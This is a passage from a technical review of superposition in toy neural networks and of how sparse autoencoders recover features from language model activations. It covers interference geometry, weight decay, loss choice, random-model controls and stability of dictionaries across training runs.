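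The ReLU makes much of the interference harmless. Neighboring corners of the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, and the other pairs have a cosine of −0.81. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the readings Wᵀh are

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. Lengthening every direction to 1.20 and setting each bias to −0.45 also sets the two small positive readings to zero and keeps the first reading at 1. The reconstruction is then exact for any single feature with value 1, but a value of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

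The pentagon fails when two non-neighboring features are active together. The output for both is 0, and the output for the feature between them is 0.45. The table gives the average squared error of each arrangement when all active features have value 1.

| Arrangement | One active feature | Two active features |
|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features, three dropped | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Two opposite pairs, one dropped | 0.2 | 0.8 |
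| Pentagon | 0 | 1.3 |

If each feature is active with probability p, inputs with two active features are 2p/(1 − p) times as common as inputs with one. Counting only these two kinds of input, the pentagon has a lower error than the opposite pairs when p is below 1/6, or about 17 percent. This fits the experiment, where the network changed from pairs to a pentagon as p fell from 20 to 10 percent, although the features there had graded values and unequal importance.

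### Rank and the number of features

The post *alternative models of superposition* points out that this network has only 15 trainable parameters and can represent five features even though WᵀW has rank 2. The rank is the number of independent directions. There can be many more features than that, because a decoder only has to tell their directions apart when few of them are active.

Unlike the rank, the nuclear norm of WᵀW roughly equals the number of stored features in superposition. WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues, so its nuclear norm is the sum of its diagonal entries. These entries are the squared lengths of the feature directions, about 1 for a stored feature and 0 for a dropped one.

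| Arrangement, with unit directions | Features stored | Rank of WᵀW | Nuclear norm of WᵀW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 5 |

All three arrangements have the same rank, so a preference for low rank doesn't favor any of them. A preference for a small nuclear norm favors storing fewer features. This nuclear norm equals the squared Frobenius norm of W, which L2 weight decay penalizes. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity as a rough count of the stored features. In this model, superposition therefore conflicts more directly with small weights than with low rank.

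### What low rank costs

Low rank does make the features overlap more. Suppose a layer has m dimensions and W contains d unit directions. The eigenvalues of WᵀW sum to d, and at most m of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least d²/m. This is also the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW. Subtracting the d diagonal entries and averaging over the rest gives the Welch bound:

average squared overlap ≥ (d − m) / (m(d − 1)).

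At least one pair must overlap by the square root of this amount or more. For 10,000 directions, this bound is 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.20 in 25 dimensions. The true minimum in 25 dimensions is higher, because the bound can be reached only if all pairs overlap equally. This is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 directions (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*), which is 325 when m is 25.

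Even an overlap of 0.20 can cause problems, because interference from several active features adds up. If ten features are active with value 1 and their overlaps with an inactive feature have random signs, the false reading for the inactive feature has a standard deviation of about √10 times the typical overlap.

| Dimensions | Typical overlap | Standard deviation of false readings | Inactive features reading above 0.5 |
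|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.09 | Almost none |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.63 | About 2,100 of 10,000 |

These figures are based on the Welch bound for the overlap and a normal approximation for the interference. In 1,000 dimensions, a simple threshold separates active from inactive features, but in 25 dimensions it would also select thousands of inactive ones.

Random directions come close to the bound without any training. In 1,000 dimensions, their typical overlap is 0.032, compared with the minimum of 0.030. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó's *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measured the interference that remains under the best linear readout and found that random directions were within 0.05 percent of the bound on the average squared overlap. Being close to the bound is therefore not evidence that a network has learned an efficient arrangement.

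Features can use many more than 25 dimensions of a matrix whose effective rank is 25. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 1,700 and 999 singular values of 1 has an effective rank of about 25, because the large value accounts for 63 percent of the total. But the other 999 directions are equally strong, and 10,000 features could share them with overlaps of about 0.03. If a later layer ignores or subtracts the dominant direction, the effective rank of what remains is 999.

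Also, the rank of a weight matrix limits only what that matrix reads or writes. A transformer's residual stream adds up the outputs of many matrices, so forty matrices of rank 25 can together write to 1,000 dimensions if they write in different directions. Low-rank weights therefore restrict the features that one layer can add, but not necessarily the whole representation.

### Sparsity, frequency and correlation

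In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, whether a network drops a feature or makes it share dimensions with other features depends mostly on how many features are active at once. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on an average input. In narrow layers, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, although all the features had the same statistics. Widening the layer moved more features into the first group until the network represented all of them.

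The cost of dropping a feature doesn't depend on the width, while the cost of interference falls as the width grows. Comparing the two, Guo and colleagues found that the width needed to represent every feature grows in proportion to

E ln(d/E),

where E is the average number of active features. Here this is about 265, which still has to be multiplied by a constant of order one. At a width of 1,000, their formulas make the interference cost about 13 percent of the cost of dropping. Doubling the number of active features nearly doubles the width required, whereas doubling the total number of features has little effect.

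Even the narrow layers stored more features than they had dimensions. Suppose a layer with m dimensions holds m perpendicular features, then stores another in the direction opposite to one of them. This reduces error whenever the new feature is active and adds error only when both are active. Each feature in this experiment was active 0.5 percent of the time, so the extra feature would remove about 200 times as much error as it added. Keeping exactly m features, as the linear model does, is therefore never best for rare, independent features.

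When some features are rarer than others, the network drops the rarest ones first and gives the frequent ones more room. Elhage and colleagues saw the same thing in two dimensions. They started from a pentagon in which each feature was active 5 percent of the time and made one feature rarer. Once that feature was rare enough, the network dropped it and the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs. This resembles a low-rank bias that removes weak directions, but the rank of WᵀW stays at 2 throughout.

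Correlation between features favors low-rank solutions. If two features always become active together and the toy network has room for only one, it stores their sum and loses their difference. Principal component analysis gives the same solution, since the sum varies more than either feature alone. With three such pairs in two dimensions, the network arranged all six features in a hexagon when inputs were sparse. As the inputs became denser, each pair gradually merged into a single direction.

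### Weight decay

Liu and colleagues used weight decay to control superposition in the toy model. They trained versions with 10 to 100 dimensions on 1,000 features. With strong decay, the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions, while with weak or negative decay it represented nearly all 1,000 features. Their negative decay pulls the length of each feature direction toward 1, so it favors representing every feature. The results agree with the nuclear-norm argument, although Liu and colleagues used a modified AdamW instead of an L2 penalty.

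The loss also depends on model size differently in the two regimes. When most features are dropped, the loss depends on how often the missing features occur, so it follows a power law in the width m only if the feature frequencies do. When all features share the space, the loss comes from squared overlaps between features and is roughly proportional to 1/m for a wide range of frequencies. Liu and colleagues report that four families of open language models fit the second pattern, and conclude that these models are in strong superposition.

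That conclusion is plausible for the vocabulary alone, which has many more tokens than the models have dimensions. But the effect of a decay coefficient in the toy model doesn't carry over to language models. A coefficient of 0.1 was enough to produce weak superposition in the toy model, and developers commonly train language models with the same value. The effect also depends on how much representing each feature lowers the loss.

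### The choice of loss

A network may need to compute with its features as well as store them. In the compressed-computation task, a network must apply the ReLU to each of 100 inputs with only 50 hidden ReLU neurons. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained such networks on inputs where each feature was active 2 percent of the time.

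With the usual squared error, or L2 loss, the network learned half of the 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, or L4 loss, it learned all of them about equally well. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same result as 4. The standard deviation of the error across features was 99.9 percent of the mean error with the L2 loss, and between 2.8 and 4.6 percent with the higher exponents.

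A higher exponent penalizes large errors more. Suppose a network can either make an error of 1 on 50 features and none on the others, or an error of 0.8 on all 100. The squared errors add up to 50 for the first option and 64 for the second, so the L2 loss favors ignoring half of the features. The fourth powers add up to 50 and about 41, so the L4 loss favors learning them all.

In the L4 network, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. To check that these combinations identify the features, the researchers moved the activation values of one feature onto the neurons of another. The second feature's output was the strongest in every case. Because the combinations overlap, the network also reduces its outputs to about 81 percent of the correct values, which limits interference with inactive features.

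This result followed a dispute about the same task. Braun and colleagues (2025) had introduced a version that seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons, but Bhagat and colleagues (2025) traced its advantage to a connection that mixed the inputs into the targets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed that connection. Borobia and colleagues also compared the two losses, using networks of four widths. After L4 training, the average squared interference under the best linear readout was 0.02 percent above the Welch bound. After L2 training, it was 19 to 32 times the bound.

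The L2 result probably differs from the pentagon, which also comes from a squared error, because the two networks have different outputs. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues ends with a ReLU and a bias that filter out interference, but the compressed-computation network ends with a linear map. When two sparse features are stored in opposite directions of one dimension, a ReLU decoder can recover nearly all of their variance as they become rarer, but Shi and colleagues report that the best linear decoder recovers only half.

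Language models are trained with the cross-entropy loss, and their layers read the residual stream through linear maps whose outputs usually go into nonlinear functions. Neither experiment matches this setting closely, so the L2 result alone doesn't imply that language models ignore half of their features.

### Learning features in sequence or together

Superposition can also change the order in which a network learns features. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a student network learns to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed number. The i-th feature is active with probability proportional to i⁻ᵃ, so features with larger i are rarer.

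Without a bottleneck, each feature has its own coefficient, whose error shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. The student therefore learns the features roughly one by one, from the most common to the rarest. By time 1,000 (the number of steps times the step size), it had learned about 400 of them.

To create superposition, Chen and colleagues compressed the features through a fixed random matrix into as few as 32 dimensions. Each direction the student trained then mixed common and rare features, and their errors fell together. In the middle of training, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the training time. Without superposition, it fell only as t^(−0.09) when a was 1.1 and all features had the same target multiplier. Training ten times as long would cut the loss by about 90 percent with superposition and 19 percent without it.

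This advantage is temporary, since the compressed student ends at a higher loss than the uncompressed one. Chen and colleagues have no explanation for the exponent of 1. The two students also differ in more than their number of dimensions, because only the compressed one has a bias and a ReLU at the output.

The random matrix also gives every feature a direction of the same length before training starts. A language model has to learn its feature directions, and a rare feature may not have a useful one early on. The model of Elhage and colleagues also learns its directions. In one example with correlated features, it first reached the linear solution of principal component analysis and later a better nonlinear one. Learned superposition might therefore begin with a low-rank phase, much like greedy low-rank learning.

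### Whether the conflict is real

In the toy model with sparse features, the pentagon has a lower loss than the solution with two features. A low-rank bias therefore gives no reason to prefer the two-feature solution once training has found the pentagon. The bias could still delay superposition or lead to a poor solution where training gets stuck.

The toy experiments show little about how often that happens. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with two hidden dimensions were hard to optimize, so they trained each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. Their results are therefore better evidence of which arrangements have low loss than of which ones a single run of gradient descent reaches.

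Low rank and superposition conflict when the loss itself, or an explicit penalty, favors dropping features. Dense or strongly correlated features favor a low-rank solution, as does a squared loss with a linear readout. Strong weight decay heavily penalizes each additional feature. A layer that is too narrow for its number of active features has to drop some even without any bias.

Outside these cases, losing dimensions mainly increases interference. If a layer is well above the critical width, halving the number of dimensions it uses roughly doubles the average squared overlap, but the layer can still represent all the features. In the toy model with 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, this would happen when going from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000. Going down to 25 would make the network drop most of its features.

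The measured weight spectra suggest that ordinary training leaves language models far from such an extreme. But nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many are active on a typical token, so its critical width is unknown.

All of these toy models also take sparse features as given. Researchers generate inputs in which few features are active and study how a network stores those features. The models explain why training could place sparse features in overlapping directions, but not why a language model's features would be sparse.

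## Sparse dictionaries fitted to language models

The features of a language model are unknown, so researchers estimate them from recorded activations, most often with a sparse autoencoder. The method assumes the dictionary hypothesis is true and searches for the dictionary that best fits the activations. To learn anything about the effects of training from the result, researchers also have to apply the method to untrained models.

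### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vectors it reconstructs. From an activation vector h it computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = Wf + b,

where f is the code and the columns of W are the dictionary directions. The language model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent trains only the autoencoder, to lower the average over many tokens of

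‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The second term is an explicit L1 penalty on the code. TopK autoencoders drop this penalty and keep only the k largest entries of each code.

The number of active entries depends heavily on the settings. With k = 64, a TopK autoencoder uses about 64 entries on every token, whether the model represents five features there or 500. If the dictionary has 16,384 entries, the average entry is active on 0.39 percent of tokens (64/16,384) for any model.

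A dictionary's reconstruction error is informative only at a given sparsity. Without a limit on active entries, a dictionary with two opposite directions per coordinate can reproduce every vector exactly, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

Researchers usually report the explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the activations' total variance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 entries on the 768-dimensional activations of a middle layer of GPT-2. With 64 active entries, the autoencoders explained 89.2 percent of the variance.

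Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a scale that runs from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the upper end require an intervention, in which researchers change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behavior. Agreement between separately trained autoencoders may also be evidence. All of these results need a control that shows what the method finds when nothing has been learned.

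### Autoencoders on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. Some of these versions matched the mean and variance of each weight matrix in the trained model, and either kept its trained token embeddings or did not. Another used the weights from before training. As a control, the researchers also ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

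A language model wrote a short description of each dictionary entry from text that activated the entry, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other text also activated it. The description's score reflected how accurate these judgments were. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored relatively low. Reconstruction measures were also broadly more similar between the trained and random versions than between either and the control.

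The dictionary entries differed between random and trained models, though. In random models, most responded to one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers", at every depth. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Training therefore seems to add features that respond to many different words, but the average score doesn't measure this.

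Random networks can produce sparse codes because they preserve sparsity already in their input. If x = Dz, where z is a sparse code, then multiplying by any matrix M gives Mx = (MD)z. The dictionary changes from D to MD, but the code is the same. Text starts out extremely sparse in this sense, since each token's embedding is a single column of the embedding matrix.

A random network may also add sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed vectors from a normal distribution through a random two-layer network. Autoencoders needed codes for these outputs that were only slightly less sparse than the codes for outputs from sparse inputs. The researchers don't know which effect matters more in transformers. Sparsity alone is therefore weak evidence of learned features, as it was for the MLP units that became sparse when trained on random data.

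The result may depend on the data. Heap and colleagues note that Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that useful concepts in a board game, unlike those in language, need not be rare in the input.

### Random directions in the dictionary

Another control keeps the trained language model but restricts what the autoencoder can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixes either the dictionary directions or the encoder weights at random values. In a weaker version, each dictionary direction can move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at least 0.8. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, with an average of at least 160 active entries per token.

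| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one entry | 0.70 | similar | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the second measure. The score with random directions matches the fully trained autoencoder's, perhaps because some of the 73,728 entries will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Descriptions of entries were also nearly as accurate when the directions stayed near their random start, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90.

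The weaker restriction leaves considerable room for learning. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. In 2,304 dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so each one can turn a long way toward a feature. The fully random directions are a stricter control, and they do clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Trained autoencoders therefore learn something about the model's activations, but almost none of it shows up in the concept-detection score.

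Korznikov and colleagues suspect that sparse autoencoders often train lazily, like networks in the kernel regime, so their error falls while their directions barely move. They present this hypothesis as a criticism of current tests rather than of sparse autoencoders in general.

### Agreement between training runs

If activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, autoencoders with different random starts should find those same directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of features matched between runs. Agreement between runs is much higher for very small dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3 percent match across five runs with 15 entries.

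Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as present in another run if its cosine similarity with some direction in that run was at least 0.7. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. They called a feature stable if at least 95 percent of the other runs contained it, and unstable if at most 5 percent did.

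| Autoencoder | Active entries | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per entry) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

Stability thus depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. With TopK and 64 active entries, the unstable share fell at first with longer training, then leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

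GPT-2's predictions depended more on the stable features. The researchers removed some features from the reconstruction, put the result back into the model and measured its prediction error. Removing stable features raised the error far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to allow for the unstable features' lower activity. Descriptions of stable features mentioned phrases more often, and fragments of words less often, than descriptions of unstable features.

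Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Descriptions could still score well, but the stable share collapsed. This partly answers the results of Heap and colleagues, because the stable share does separate trained from random models, but it doesn't show why they differ. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so if the random model's features are mostly single tokens, 16,384 entries can't cover them all, and different runs might learn different ones.

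Many unstable features seem to be different descriptions of the same low-rank structure. Their directions had an effective rank of 59 to 65 percent of the number of dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable features. There were fewer unstable features, but with random directions this would lower the effective rank by only about 6 percent. The unstable features also covered closely matching subspaces in different runs.

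In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues confined 20 of 100 true features to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time. Low-rank structure can therefore make a sparse dictionary ambiguous.

Agreement alone doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct. Principal component analysis usually gives the same directions every time on the same data, yet those directions need not be features. Comparing dictionaries trained on different datasets is a harder test. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained autoencoders for two text-embedding models on five kinds of data. Between 26 and 59 percent of features matched across pairs of datasets, while the share of principal components that matched was mostly 0 percent and never above 15 percent.

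### Dense features and leftover error

Some properties may need more than one direction. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. A dictionary of eight evenly spaced directions, with one active at a time, would explain 95 percent of the variance on the circle, and sixteen directions would explain 98.7 percent. Each direction would respond to a range of hours and look like a separate feature, although the model has a single continuous variable.

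Rotating the eight directions together would give the same error, so the data don't determine where they point. Two runs could choose different rotations and still appear to agree, because each direction from one run would be within 22.5 degrees of a direction from the other. The cosine between them would be at least 0.92, well above the threshold of 0.7. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue that we should also expect runs to disagree when a concept has several dimensions, because several sets of directions describe it equally well.

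An autoencoder tends to represent data using the kind of structure it can express. For example, it represents a circle as separate directions, and a TopK autoencoder uses the same number of dictionary entries for simple and complicated tokens.

Features that are active on most tokens fit the dictionary hypothesis poorly, but an autoencoder can handle a few of them. Each takes up one of the k active entries on most tokens, and the constant b absorbs its average. A dense component that varies along hundreds of directions on every token is a bigger problem. For example, 64 active entries can't accurately reproduce independent variation along 200 directions with a dictionary of any practical size.

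Such a component would leave an error that larger dictionaries barely reduce. Rare features could have the same effect. If the i-th most common feature contributes variance in proportion to i^(−1.2), and a dictionary holds the m most common ones, the missing variance is roughly proportional to m^(−0.2), so doubling the dictionary removes only 13 percent of the error. To tell the two causes apart, researchers would have to check whether the error keeps falling as the dictionary grows or levels off above zero.

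Adding active entries also reduces the unexplained variance slowly. In the GPT-2 autoencoders, going from 32 to 80 active entries lowered it from 13.8 to 9.8 percent. If it kept falling as a power law at the same dictionary size, reaching 5 percent would take nearly 500 active entries, which is hardly sparse for a layer with 768 dimensions. A larger dictionary would probably need fewer.

### What theory says about recovery

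Under suitable assumptions, a sparse dictionary is unique. Suppose every activation is exactly Wf, where W is the dictionary and f is a code with at most K active features. Two such codes differ in at most 2K entries. If W never shrinks a vector with at most 2K nonzero entries by more than a fixed factor, different codes give different activations, so for a given W the activation determines the code.

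Peng and colleagues proved that if the features also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, no other dictionary that meets the same condition can describe all the activations exactly with a smaller maximum number of active features. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least 2K active features on some inputs.

One example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree alone, which would take a second word, such as "nosidewalk". The person might as well have started with separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

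They also proved that, under further assumptions, a dictionary that is too small still approximately recovers the most common features. If those assumptions hold, features in a small dictionary should also appear in larger ones. About 70 percent of features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This is compatible with the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose found, because their large dictionary contains many rare features that a small one would leave out.

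The proof requires a dictionary whose error is within a constant factor of the minimum, and training may not find one. Tang and colleagues give an example with two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an autoencoder in which one unit responds to both and outputs (0.5, 0.5) each time. The errors, (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), are at right angles to the output, so making the unit respond more or less strongly can't reduce them to first order. Changing the output direction doesn't help either, because it already points midway between the features. A second unit could separate the features, but if it is inactive on both, it receives no gradient. Training can therefore stop with one unit that mixes the features and one dead unit.

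Tang and colleagues proved that such traps are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among units so that at least two features share a unit, there is a solution with that division whose error is positive and can't be reduced by changing only the encoder or only the decoder while the same units stay active. When they restarted dead units during training on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss was lower.

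They use the same theory to explain feature absorption, in which a general entry stops responding to some of its special cases. For example, an entry for dogs might respond to every breed except border collies, which have their own entry. They show that if an encoder can assign all breeds to one unit, it can also produce this split.

The sparsity penalty can even encourage absorption. Suppose "dog" and "border collie" have perpendicular directions and both have value 1. Separate entries give a code with an L1 norm of 2, while one entry along their combined direction gives a norm of √2, about 1.41. Both codes reconstruct the activation exactly, so the merged entry has the lower penalty.

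Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. When all features were equally common, the TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other types of autoencoder recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. When the frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent, mainly the most common features, while all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance with a mostly wrong dictionary, even when the true features are sparse.

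### Varying the training itself

None of these tests shows which part of training produces the features. A direct test would change how a network trains and measure the effect on the dictionary fitted to it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) did this for dropout, adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead the network) and network width.

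One study fitted a sparse autoencoder to each of its networks and calculated each dictionary entry's share of the total activation. It then applied the formula for effective rank to these shares to count the effective features, and defined superposition as more than one effective feature per neuron.

- **Dropout:** In small networks that determined whether groups of bits contained an odd number of ones, dropout reduced the count by up to half. The effect was strongest in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that dropout makes each feature occupy several neurons, which leaves less room for others.
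- **Adversarial training:** The count up to doubled in image classifiers with two classes and fell by up to 60 percent with ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features.
- **Grokking:** In a network learning modular addition, the count dropped sharply when the network began to generalize.

Bereska and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and the count depends on the autoencoder's settings. The count also doesn't measure how sparse the codes are. If 1,000 entries contribute equally over a whole dataset, the count is 1,000 whether each input activates one entry or all of them. The experiments show that training choices can change a dictionary, but they don't test whether a bias toward a small L1 norm or low rank makes codes sparser.

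For such a test, researchers would train otherwise identical transformers with different optimizers, amounts of weight decay, initial scales and depths. The models would need nearly equal loss, because implicit bias concerns solutions that fit equally well. Researchers would then fit the same type of autoencoder to each model and compare how many active entries it needs for the same effect on the model's predictions. Explained variance alone could mislead, since Adam creates outlier coordinates. If these coordinates accounted for 80 percent of the variance, a dictionary that captured only them would explain 80 percent.

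Each model would also need several training runs and a version with random weights of matched size. The most useful addition would be synthetic training data with known features, which would be sparse in one dataset and always active in the other. If codes became sparse only on the first dataset, the sparsity would come from the data. If smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay also made codes sparser on the second, at the same loss, that would be direct evidence that training favors sparse features.
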